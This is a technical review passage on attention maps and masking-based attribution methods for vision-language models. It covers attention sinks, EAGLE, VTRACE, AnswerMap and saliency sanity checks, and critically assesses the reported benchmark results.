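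Information from the image moves into text tokens in earlier layers and then into later text tokens, so an attention map from a late layer can be dark over an object that the answer depends on. This is probably why LLaVA-1.5 could answer science questions without its image tokens after about layer 12.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5's attention over the image narrows sharply at layer 2 and then changes little for about 28 layers. The image states also change little until the last few layers. They conclude that a late attention map reflects processing that happened many layers earlier. This is plausible, but their measurements don't trace what information moved or when.

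### Finding sinks by their hidden states

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5's maps highlight the same irrelevant patches for every word. The hidden states of these tokens have extreme values in a few fixed channels, and the start-of-text token, a well-known attention sink in language models, has extreme values in the same channels. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these are channels 1415 and 2533, so the test for a hidden state *x* with *D* channels is

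$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_{c}x_c^2}}\;\ge 20$$

They then stopped the text tokens from attending to the sinks, the image tokens that pass this test. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. The sinks also contributed less to the text states than other image tokens did. But later image tokens could still attend to the sinks and pass their content on to the text, so the experiment shows only that the model can do without direct attention from text tokens to sinks.

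Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the sinks' attention to other image tokens, in heads that focus on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, from 31.1 to 33.7. However, they also moved the text sinks' attention, which can be over half of the total, so the gain doesn't show that attention to the *image* sinks had been wasted. When Zhang and colleagues redistributed only the image sinks' attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve.

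### Keys that match the text sink

Zhang and colleagues studied what makes an image token a sink in ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. They defined a sink as an image token outside the relevant object's box that receives at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In seven models, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

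Their test compares an image token's key with the key of the text sink *t*, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. It first subtracts the average image key $\bar k$ from both:

$$c_j=\cos\big(k_j-\bar k,\;k_t-\bar k\big)$$

In all seven models, a sink scored higher than another image token at least 99% of the time. The length of the hidden state, a measure related to Kang and colleagues' test, worked well in some model families but did worse than chance in two of the three Gemma-4 models.

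To check whether this alignment causes the attention, they edited keys in one layer of four models, using 20 images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut the sinks' share of the image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. When eight random image tokens were given the text sink's key, they drew 91% to 97% of the image attention. Pixtral needed a slightly different edit because all its image keys point away from the text sink.

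The main intervention applies a similar edit in every layer. For each image token with *c<sub>j</sub>* above 0.5, it sets the key's component along the text sink's direction to the median for all image tokens. The table gives the results on V\* before and after the edit, in per cent. The last column is the KL divergence between the first answer token's distributions before and after the edit, which is 0 if they are identical.

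| Model | Attention on text sink | Brightest image token in object's box | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 63 → 63 | 28 → 23 | 68 → 61 | 0.039 |
| Gemma-4-12B | – | 1 → 0 | 68 → 65 | 0.531 |

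In the first four models, the attention returns to the text sink. The answers barely change because the image sinks have small value vectors, less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens, that point in much the same direction as the text sink's. In the layer where the image sinks are strongest, they hold 29% to 77% of the image attention, but their contribution is only 3% to 16% as long as the full attention output.

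In most of Gemma-4's layers, by contrast, a token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the question cannot attend to the text sink, which comes before the image. Image tokens seem to act as sinks instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fit within this limit, the image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Gemma-4's sinks also have values of ordinary size and dominate the output of these layers, so a bright sink on its attention map reflects a real contribution to that output.

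The edit also reduces the accuracy of small models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it creates a new attention sink in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited restores nearly all the lost accuracy.

The relevant object receives no more attention in the cleaned map than before, and is the brightest region only because the sinks are no longer brighter. The unchanged answers show that the sinks were unnecessary, but not that the remaining bright patches produced the answer. These results support a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the cleaned map again shows where the model looks.

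They also used the maps to choose a region to enlarge and show the model again. Across 28 model-benchmark combinations, this raised accuracy by 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. The cleaned map is therefore better at finding the relevant region, but the gain doesn't show that the model used that region the first time, because a close-up of the right object could help even if the model had initially ignored it.

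### Sinks inherited from the image encoder

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) viewed some sinks more favourably in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. They studied tokens that already have unusually large norms in the image encoder, like the outlier patches in CLIP. An image typically has three to five such tokens. In LLaVA-7B, each received on average 1.13% of the attention from the answer, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token and 1.27% for a sink that forms in the language model.

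Luo and colleagues examined what the encoder sinks contain by running image tokens through the language model without letting them exchange information, and recording the words it predicted from each. In 300 pictures of cats, the sinks were strongly associated with "cat", and other tokens much less so. They also gave the language model only the sinks or only the other image tokens. The sinks alone worked well for general questions about simple images, while leaving them out helped with questions about details.

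These experiments show that encoder sinks contain useful information, but not how much the model relies on it when all the other image tokens are present.

Kang and colleagues probably did not block the encoder sinks. In LLaVA-7B, these sinks have extreme values in channels 982, 2494 and 3263, but Kang and colleagues' test examines only channels 1415 and 2533. Luo and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have mixed the two kinds of sink, but Luo and colleagues' own measurements imply that this test would miss most encoder sinks. The finding that sinks are dispensable may therefore not apply to encoder sinks.

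The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is less direct because they did not test LLaVA and used a much stricter threshold. Their threshold is 100 times the average attention per image token, which is 17% of all the attention on a 576-token image. The encoder sinks average only about seven times as much attention as ordinary tokens, although they could exceed the threshold in particular layers. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and sinks take 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. This suggests that the sinks in Zhang and colleagues' study form mainly in the language model.

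A direct test would identify both groups in the same model and remove each separately. The difference between the groups affects how to interpret a map, because a bright encoder sink in the background may mark a token that supplied information about the cat, even though the cat is elsewhere in the picture.

### GLIMPSE

Attention can be combined with gradients to account for small value vectors. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to an attention weight depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies, so a sink with a tiny value usually has a tiny gradient too. *GLIMPSE*, a method by Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, builds on Chefer and colleagues' relevance method in this way and produces one map for a whole answer:

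1. For each generated token, it multiplies attention weights by their gradients, as Chefer and colleagues do.
2. It averages the heads of each layer, giving more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. This gives a matrix *E*<sub>ℓ</sub>.
3. Starting from the identity matrix, it carries relevance through the layers with the update

$$R\leftarrow R+(I+a_\ell E_\ell)R$$

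4. It averages the maps for all the answer tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the model predicted confidently and that are closely linked to the prompt.

A layer's weight *a*<sub>ℓ</sub> grows with the size of its gradients and with its depth. Shen tested the method on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, using questions for which people had marked the regions needed to answer them. The deletion and insertion areas below cover the first 30% of patches.

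| Map | Rank correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Chefer relevance, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer relevance, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE outperforms the other methods, but the human maps, which contain no information about the model, do even better. A method can therefore score well on these questions by finding the region a person would need to answer them, even if it doesn't trace the model's computation correctly.

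The results also depend heavily on the preference for deep layers. Before gradients are taken into account, the last 20 layers receive about 98% of the weight. Without this preference, another measure of agreement with the human maps fell from 1.014 to −0.210, where 0 is chance. Shen attributes the drop to noise from early layers. But if text tokens collect most of their visual information in early or middle layers, as they seem to in LLaVA, the preference gives little weight to the layers where they collect it.

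### Attribution through long reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the image can affect the answer through the words the model generates while reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the important evidence is an officer's cap. The cap ranks 164th among 176 image patches by direct contribution to the answer, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd when the paper's method, VTRACE, adds up all paths, including those through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

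VTRACE first estimates how much each token *i* contributes directly to each later token *j*. Let $\Delta_j$ be the total update that a layer's attention step makes at *j*, and let $\tilde f_i$ be the value vector of *i* after the output projection, minus the average for tokens of its type (image or text). The direct contribution, averaged over *L* layers, is

$$W_{ij}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\max\big(0,\sum_h\alpha_{ji}^{\ell,h}\,\tilde f_i^{\,\ell,h}\cdot\Delta_j^{\ell}\big)}{\|\Delta_j^{\ell}\|}$$

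After dividing *W* by its largest entry to get $\hat W$, the method adds up paths of every length:

$$R=\gamma\hat W+\gamma^2\hat W^2+\gamma^3\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

where γ sets how much longer paths count. Suppose γ is 1 and a patch on the cap has a direct link of 0.05 to the answer. It also has links of 0.4 to "wearing" and to "badge", and each word has a link of 0.5 to the answer. The total is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.45, which puts the cap ahead of a background patch with only a direct link of 0.3.

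Finally, VTRACE blanks out the image tokens, then the prompt tokens, then both, to estimate how much credit each type should receive overall. VTRACE can then rank image patches and words together, but the order of the patches relative to each other doesn't change.

Yuan and colleagues kept the original response fixed and measured how its probability changed as they removed or restored image tokens. Averaged over six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE had an insertion area of 0.64 and a deletion area of 0.34, compared with 0.58 and 0.41 for attention rollout. In a separate comparison, leaving out the indirect paths lowered insertion from 0.631 to 0.578 and raised deletion from 0.327 to 0.362.

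The indirect paths therefore improve the ranking, but they are not literal routes through the network. Because *W* averages over layers, a path can combine a link into a word at layer 30 with a link out of the same word at layer 5. Information cannot flow backwards through the layers, and information from a late layer can reach the early layers of later positions only through the words the model writes next. The links also omit the feed-forward networks and any evidence against a word.

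### Masking the regions that attention highlights

Mann and colleagues tested whether sharply focused attention indicates a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Across 3,090 questions, correctness was almost uncorrelated with the number of separate attention spots (0.001) and with how spread out the attention was (−0.012). This is evidence against using sharp maps as a sign of reliability, but the maps could still be faithful, since a faithful map can show the evidence behind a wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) likewise found that models often attend to the right region in their deep layers and still answer incorrectly.

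Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Showing that these patches matter more than others would require comparing these drops with those from masking a random 30%.

*AnswerMap* (2026) includes such a control. It divides each image into 64 cells and greys out the eight that a map ranks highest. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers that this changed. TextVQA's questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA's are about objects and their relations.

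| Region removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Chefer relevance | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Attention did better than chance on TextVQA but not on GQA, while adding gradients made a large difference on both. *AnswerMap* attributes the poor agreement between attention and the places the model points to to sinks, and sinks may also explain these results. Zhang and colleagues' key edit works on the same model, so repeating the test with cleaned maps would show how much of the problem comes from sinks.

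Attention can also pass a controlled test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports that masking the regions its model's visual grounder attended to lowered accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. The relevant objects in V\* are so small that random masks usually miss them, but the result shows that the highlighted regions contained evidence the model needed.

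The faithfulness of attention may vary within a single model as well as between models and tasks. According to *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* that it varies from one input to another, and that often no attended region is necessary by itself. Redundant evidence could explain the second finding. If a picture contains two dogs and the question is whether there is a dog, masking either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model uses both.

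## Attribution by masking parts of the image

Masking methods change the image itself, so they don't depend on attention weights or the choice of a layer. They are simple to apply to CLIP because every altered image still gets a score for the same text. A generative model may write a different answer for each altered image, so researchers must first decide what to measure.

### Fixed-prefix scoring

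Li and colleagues, who developed TAM, argue that masking tests are invalid for generative models. A classifier always has a score for "dog", but hiding part of an image can remove that word from a caption or change the words before it, which leaves no comparable confidence. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a change, in which LLaVA-1.5 attributed a painting to Leonardo da Vinci when given the clear image and to Vincent van Gogh when given a fully blurred one. Li and colleagues also object that masking requires one run for every combination of word and region.

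Fixed-prefix scoring avoids the first problem because it generates no new text and only rescores the original token after the original prompt and earlier words. For token *x<sub>t</sub>*, image *I* and hidden region *M*, the score and the effect of hiding *M* are

$$s_t(I)=\log p(x_t\mid I,\text{prompt},x_{<t})\qquad\qquad \Delta_t(M)=s_t(I)-s_t(I_{\setminus M})$$

where $I_{\setminus M}$ is the image with *M* replaced by a filler. Liang and colleagues use this score in their deletion and insertion tests. The target and its context stay the same, so any difference must come from the image. The cost is also lower than Li and colleagues suggest, because a single run over the original answer gives the probabilities of all its tokens. The number of runs depends on the number of altered images, not on the number of words.

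However, the score leaves out the image's influence through the earlier words. Suppose a model writes "a black dog" with a probability of 0.5 for "black" and 0.9 for "dog" after "a black". Hiding the dog lowers these to 0.05 and 0.6. The phrase becomes 15 times less likely, but a factor of 10 comes from "black" and only 1.5 from "dog". A fixed-prefix map for "dog" therefore shows a weak dependence on the animal, since "a black" already makes "dog" a reasonable guess. The same happens within words. Once LLaVA-1.5 has written the first piece of "Leonardo", the remaining pieces barely depend on the painting.

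Adding the log-probabilities of all the tokens captures both effects, but only for that exact answer, and doesn't show what the model would have written instead. The deletion test in *AnswerMap* measures this more directly by hiding the region, asking the question again, and checking whether the answer changes. That works for short answers, but not for a single word in the middle of a caption.

### Optimising a mask

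Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++, a method for image classifiers that finds an informative mask by gradient descent. It needs one score to optimise, so they first select the answer tokens that depend on the image. They score the original answer with the image *I* and with a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$, and compare the two for each token:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log p(x_t\mid I,\text{prompt},x_{<t})-\log p(x_t\mid\tilde I,\text{prompt},x_{<t})$$

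The method keeps tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold. It leaves out the first token of the answer, which often determines the structure of the sentence. The score *f* is the sum of the remaining tokens' log-probabilities.

The mask *M* has a value for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with its blurred version. The method then minimises

$$f\big(I\odot M+\tilde I\odot(1-M)\big)-f\big(I\odot(1-M)+\tilde I\odot M\big)+g(M)$$

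The first term rewards hiding regions whose removal lowers the score. The second rewards regions that support the answer when the rest of the image is blurred. The penalty *g* keeps the hidden area small and smooth, and 1 − *M* is the saliency map. Because the optimisation can easily settle on a poor solution, Xing and colleagues add another penalty that smooths the problem at the start and then fades.

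They tested the maps on questions from MMVP, a benchmark built from images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. They rescaled the scores so that the blurred image scores 0 and the original scores 1. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the deletion area was 0.366, compared with 0.679 for Grad-CAM and 0.778 for Chefer and colleagues' relevance method. The insertion area was 0.811, compared with 0.441 and 0.418, respectively.

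Selecting tokens contributed little to this result, since optimising the probability of the whole answer still gave an insertion area of 0.784. The choice of filler mattered more, as using a blank image instead of the blurred one reduced the insertion area to 0.644.

### EAGLE

EAGLE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, needs only the model's output probabilities. It divides the image into a set *V* of about 64 superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour, and looks for the order in which they matter most. For a set of regions *S* and a single target token, it maximises

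$$F(S)=\underbrace{p(x_t\mid S)}_{\text{insight}}+\underbrace{1-p(x_t\mid V\setminus S)}_{\text{necessity}}$$

with the prompt and earlier answer tokens fixed. The insight score is high if *S* is sufficient for the token when everything else is hidden. The necessity score is high if hiding *S* makes the token unlikely. For a phrase or a whole answer, EAGLE adds up the scores of the tokens.

Trying every possible set would take too long, so the search is greedy. It tests each region alone, keeps the best one, tests each remaining region together with it, and continues until it has ranked them all. The invented boat photograph from the introduction, with its scores read as probabilities, shows the first round:

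| Region | Probability with only this region | Probability without it | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Shore | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Boat | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The search picks the water first. In the next round, adding the shore gives *F* = 1.50 and adding the boat gives 1.40, so the shore comes second. The final order is water, shore, boat, sky, the same as in Map A.

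With *N* regions, the search tests *N* + (*N* − 1) + … + 1 = ½*N*² + ½*N* candidates, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Each candidate requires two altered images, one for each half of *F*, so the number of model calls is probably about twice the number of candidates, although Chen and colleagues give the two as equal. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted about 4,150 calls per image for greedy search on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

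### What EAGLE's scores measure

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for COCO images. Sensitive tokens are those whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is hidden.

| Method | Insertion, all tokens | Deletion, all tokens | Insertion, sensitive tokens | Deletion, sensitive tokens | Seconds per image | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
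| LLaVA-CAM | 0.5298 | 0.5317 | 0.4124 | 0.4115 | 15.4 | 37.25 |
| iGOS++ | 0.5293 | 0.5168 | 0.4101 | 0.3815 | 36.3 | 48.18 |
| EAGLE | 0.5970 | 0.4554 | 0.5344 | 0.2809 | 258.4 | 16.07 |

LLaVA-CAM's insertion and deletion areas are almost equal. A random ranking would also give equal areas on average if both tests use the same filler, so LLaVA-CAM's ranking may be no better than chance here. EAGLE's ranking is clearly better, but EAGLE takes about 17 times as long.

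EAGLE also searches for nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Let *S<sub>r</sub>* be the first *r* regions in the ranking. The search tries to maximise the sum of *F* over all these sets:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{N}F(S_r)=\sum_{r=1}^{N}p(x_t\mid S_r)+\sum_{r=1}^{N}\big(1-p(x_t\mid V\setminus S_r)\big)$$

The first sum is the insertion curve, and the second is the deletion curve turned upside down, so maximising the total is almost the same as maximising the insertion area minus the deletion area. Chen and colleagues' ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fits this, because each score mainly improved the area it corresponds to. Searching with the insight score alone gave an insertion area of 0.698 and a deletion area of 0.525, while the necessity score alone gave 0.618 and 0.461 (a lower deletion area is better).

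The high scores show that the search works and that rankings much better than LLaVA-CAM's exist. The same rankings might score lower with a different filler or a different division into regions, so a test that changed both would be more independent.

iGOS++ also optimises for deletion and insertion, yet does poorly in this comparison. On MMVP, its insertion area exceeds its deletion area by only 0.002 in Chen and colleagues' test, compared with 0.445 in Xing and colleagues' own. Part of the difference comes from the rescaling and from Xing and colleagues' choice of questions that need the image. The filler may also contribute, since iGOS++ optimises its mask against a blurred image, while Chen and colleagues appear to hide regions with black.

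### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest point lies on the object the word names. The table gives Chen and colleagues' success rates on COCO, in per cent, with each object's location defined by its outline.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 14.3 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| iGOS++ | 55.8 | 49.7 | 59.6 | 51.8 |
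| EAGLE | 77.9 | 77.5 | 73.8 | 77.6 |

EAGLE doesn't optimise for this test, so its result is more independent evidence, although of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The result suggests that these models usually rely on the object itself when they name it.

TAM's very low score on LLaVA-1.5 is harder to interpret, because Liang and colleagues found that TAM's overlap with objects was about the same on LLaVA-1.5-7B (27.65%) as on Qwen2-VL-2B (27.37%). TAM may cover the object on LLaVA-1.5 but put its brightest point elsewhere, or the two implementations may differ. The LLaVA-1.5 comparison also probably used only 77 words, since all its published success rates are multiples of 1/77, but that is enough to rule out chance for so large a gap.

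### Removing the regions behind a hallucination

Chen and colleagues also applied EAGLE to hallucinated objects. They used RePOPE, a benchmark with corrected labels and yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. For each wrong answer, they ranked the image regions by their effect on the probability of the correct answer, then removed the misleading regions until the model's answer changed.

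With EAGLE, removing at most a tenth of the regions corrected 77.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, compared with 37.5% for iGOS++ and 18.75% for TAM. The regions EAGLE identified often resembled the object the model had wrongly reported, such as something shaped like a surfboard when the model reported a snowboard.

This procedure can help diagnose an error, but only if the right answer is already known. The search also tries thousands of altered images and keeps those that push the model towards that answer, so some corrections may be side effects of the alteration. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL first answered that a picture contained no truck. After the removal, its answer described a truck partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo", which was presumably the mask. A useful control would be to search in the same way for regions whose removal turns correct answers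 into wrong ones. If these were just as easy to find, a successful correction would be weak evidence about the cause of the original error.

### How language priors weaken the maps

Hiding parts of an image reveals little when a model can answer from the question alone. When Xing and colleagues blurred the whole image, the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer fell by less than 30% for 25.3% of the questions in MMVP, but for only 7.5% of those in MMStar, whose questions people had checked to make sure they required the image. They excluded questions that any of their models could answer largely without the image, which left 35% of MMVP and 47% of MMStar. Their deletion and insertion results therefore cover only questions where the image substantially affected every model's answer.

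Language priors also weaken the results for the questions that remain, because answers often repeat words from the question, which the model can predict without the image. In a ten-token answer, nine tokens might keep a probability of 0.95 whatever the image contains, while one falls from 0.90 to 0.10 when the relevant object is hidden. The average then falls only from 0.945 to 0.865, so even a perfect map can score only slightly better than a poor one. This fits EAGLE's results on LLaVA-1.5, where the gap between the insertion and deletion areas is 0.142 for COCO captions but 0.049 for MMVP answers. When only the sensitive tokens are counted, the MMVP gap rises to 0.184.

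To measure how much a token depends on the image, Chen and colleagues follow its probability as EAGLE restores the regions in order. The influence score adds up how far each probability is above the lowest one:

$$I_t=\sum_{r=1}^{N}\Big(p(x_t\mid S_r)-\min_{j\ge 1}p(x_t\mid S_j)\Big)$$

A low influence score suggests that the token comes mainly from the language prior. Chen and colleagues prefer this score to comparing the full image with no image, because the token's probability can rise and then fall as regions appear. If the probability is 0.30 with no image, then 0.80, 0.60 and finally 0.35 with the full image, the comparison gives 0.05, while the influence score is 0.85.

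However, the formula's minimum doesn't include the empty image. If one small region raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90 and it stays there, every term is zero, and the score wrongly suggests that the image had no influence. Including the empty image would fix this. The method's pseudocode differs from the formula by subtracting each probability from the highest one. This favours tokens whose probability rises late, while the formula favours those whose probability rises early.

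### Subtracting what the context predicts

*Predictive context residualization*, part of Liang and colleagues' ERCR method, is the version of TAM's subtraction that gives more weight to the maps of unrelated earlier words. It uses rank-biased overlap to compare the model's 50 most likely next tokens at an earlier position *j* with those at the target position *t*. If $R_j^d$ contains the first *d* tokens of list *j*, the overlap is approximately

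$$r_j=(1-\rho)\sum_{d=1}^{50}\rho^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|R_j^d\cap R_t^d|}{d},\qquad \rho=0.8$$

The map from position *j* then gets a weight proportional to 1 − *r<sub>j</sub>*.

Agreement near the top of the lists counts most, with the first rank receiving 20% of the total weight and the second 16%. When the target is "dog", the map from an earlier position gets little weight if the model predicted "dog", "puppy" or "cat" there, and more if it predicted a comma or "and".

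The method subtracts a spatial pattern that the target's map shares with other maps. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how predictable the target is from the text. If the earlier words alone made "dog" certain, the map for "dog" could still be bright, even though hiding the dog wouldn't change the prediction.

Fixed-prefix scoring can detect such a failure, and ERCR's results are favourable on average. With Qwen2-VL-2B, deleting the top 10% of pixels lowered the log-probability of object words by 1.205 with ERCR and 0.942 with TAM, leaving about 30% and 39% of the original probability. Restoring the top 30% of pixels to an otherwise hidden image gave nearly equal gains of 2.825 and 2.792. But ERCR also averages maps from three image sizes, and the test doesn't include residualization alone, so the subtraction's contribution can't be determined from these results.

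### Cheaper searches

EAGLE takes up to 804 seconds per caption on InternVL3.5-4B, which limits its use. Using larger regions shortens this. With 36 regions instead of 64, the number of candidates falls from 2,080 to 666, while the insertion area on Qwen2.5-VL-7B falls only from 0.701 to 0.687.

*PhaseWin* (2026) discards weak candidates and compares the others in small groups instead of rescoring every remaining region at each step, so the number of model calls grows almost in proportion to the number of regions. Its guarantee of near-greedy results assumes that adding a region never lowers the score and that each region adds less as more of the image becomes visible. Generative models can break both assumptions, because a probability can fall as regions appear and some regions help only in combination. In the boat example, the shore adds nothing until the water is visible.

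Greedy search can also go wrong on such combinations because it evaluates one region at a time. Gu and colleagues therefore propose TRACE, which searches for a good set of a fixed size. It samples many random sets, keeps those that give the target the highest probability, makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeats. The resulting set can serve as a map by itself or as the starting point for a full ranking. The table compares the options on POPE, another set of yes-or-no questions about objects.

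| Search | Qwen2.5-VL-3B insertion | Qwen2.5-VL-3B calls | LLaVA-1.5-7B insertion | LLaVA-1.5-7B calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.9305 | 4,150 | 0.9152 | 4,250 |
| PhaseWin | 0.9253 | 2,240 | 0.9090 | 1,540 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.9353 | 3,980 | 0.9165 | 4,100 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.9299 | 2,100 | 0.9102 | 1,430 |

PhaseWin cuts the number of calls by about half or more, with slightly worse insertion scores. Its deletion scores worsen more. For Qwen2.5-VL, the area under the deletion curve is 0.416, compared with 0.371 for greedy search. Starting from TRACE's set takes only about 4% fewer calls than a full greedy search.

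TRACE is more useful when a single set of regions is enough, since finding one takes 16 to 22 seconds per image. On RePOPE, showing the model only these regions corrected 94.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors and 96.0% of LLaVA-1.5's. These rates overstate how well the regions explain the errors, because TRACE selects regions that give the correct answer a high probability when shown alone. If the model has reported an object that isn't there, hiding most of the picture may be enough to change "yes" to "no". Testing random regions of the same total size would show how often this happens.

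For models that write thousands of reasoning tokens, even these searches are too slow to run for each token. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) replaces repeated masking with a linear formula that estimates a region's effect from attention features the model has already computed. This adds almost no time, but the accuracy of the estimates is limited by how well attention features predict the effect of masking.

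### Maps from answer probabilities

*AnswerMap* needs only 16 model calls. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands and shows each band to the model alone, asking whether the object or other content in question is in it. The relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" give a value for each band, and each cell of the map is the product of its row's and column's values:

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

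Each cell's score is its row score multiplied by its column score. A row score of 0.9 and a column score of 0.8 give the cell 0.72, but if the column score is 0.1, the cell gets 0.09. Because the method doesn't need access to a model's internals, it also works on closed models that report token probabilities, such as GPT-6-sol.

Hiding the eight cells that *AnswerMap* scored highest changed 53.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers on TextVQA and 22.4% on GQA. Choosing the cells by ordinary occlusion, which hides one cell at a time and needs 65 calls, changed 48.8% and 18.2%. One reason may be that occlusion gives redundant evidence a low score, such as a word that appears on two signs, while *AnswerMap* can detect each sign in its own band.

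The *AnswerMap* maps also agree with the locations the model gives when asked to point at an object. The cell containing that point outranked a random cell 82.4% of the time, compared with 64.9% for occlusion and 38.0% for attention. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because pointing and *AnswerMap* both involve asking the model where something is. A model could answer both questions correctly and still have used something else, such as the water around a boat, to produce its original answer.

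The same limitation applies to the claim that the map depends on the image by construction. The language prior affects all the bands alike, so it can't make one part of the map brighter than another. This guarantees that the map depends on the image, but not that the answer does. If the original answer came entirely from the language prior, *AnswerMap* could still highlight the object.

Multiplying rows and columns also creates false highlights. If one dog is at the top left and another at the bottom right, the map also highlights the top right and bottom left, because their rows and columns each contain a dog.

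*AnswerMap* also examined 4,006 "yes" answers on POPE, 223 of them hallucinated. The map's highest value separated hallucinated from correct answers fairly well, with a score of 0.833 where 0.5 is chance. Hiding the highlighted region reversed 69.5% of the hallucinated answers, while hiding a random region reversed 11.2%. For correct answers, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%. Many of the hallucinations therefore depended on something in the image, like the surfboard shape in EAGLE's example, and didn't come from the language prior alone.

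## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

Most of the evidence about saliency maps comes from their overlap with hand-drawn outlines and from the deletion and insertion tests. Neither approach directly checks whether a map depends on what the model has learned. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, can draw a convincing outline of a bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods produce maps that look much like an edge detector's output, and they proposed two tests to identify such methods.

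### Randomising the weights and the labels

The first test destroys the learned weights step by step:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image and label.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

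If a map depends on the learned weights, randomising them should change it. In a linear model with the score *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, for example, the gradient map is (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>), so new weights give a new map. A variant of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains the same architecture until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the model can only guess on new images. If its maps for new images still resemble those of the properly trained model, the maps can't be explaining how the properly trained model connects images with labels.

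Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random.

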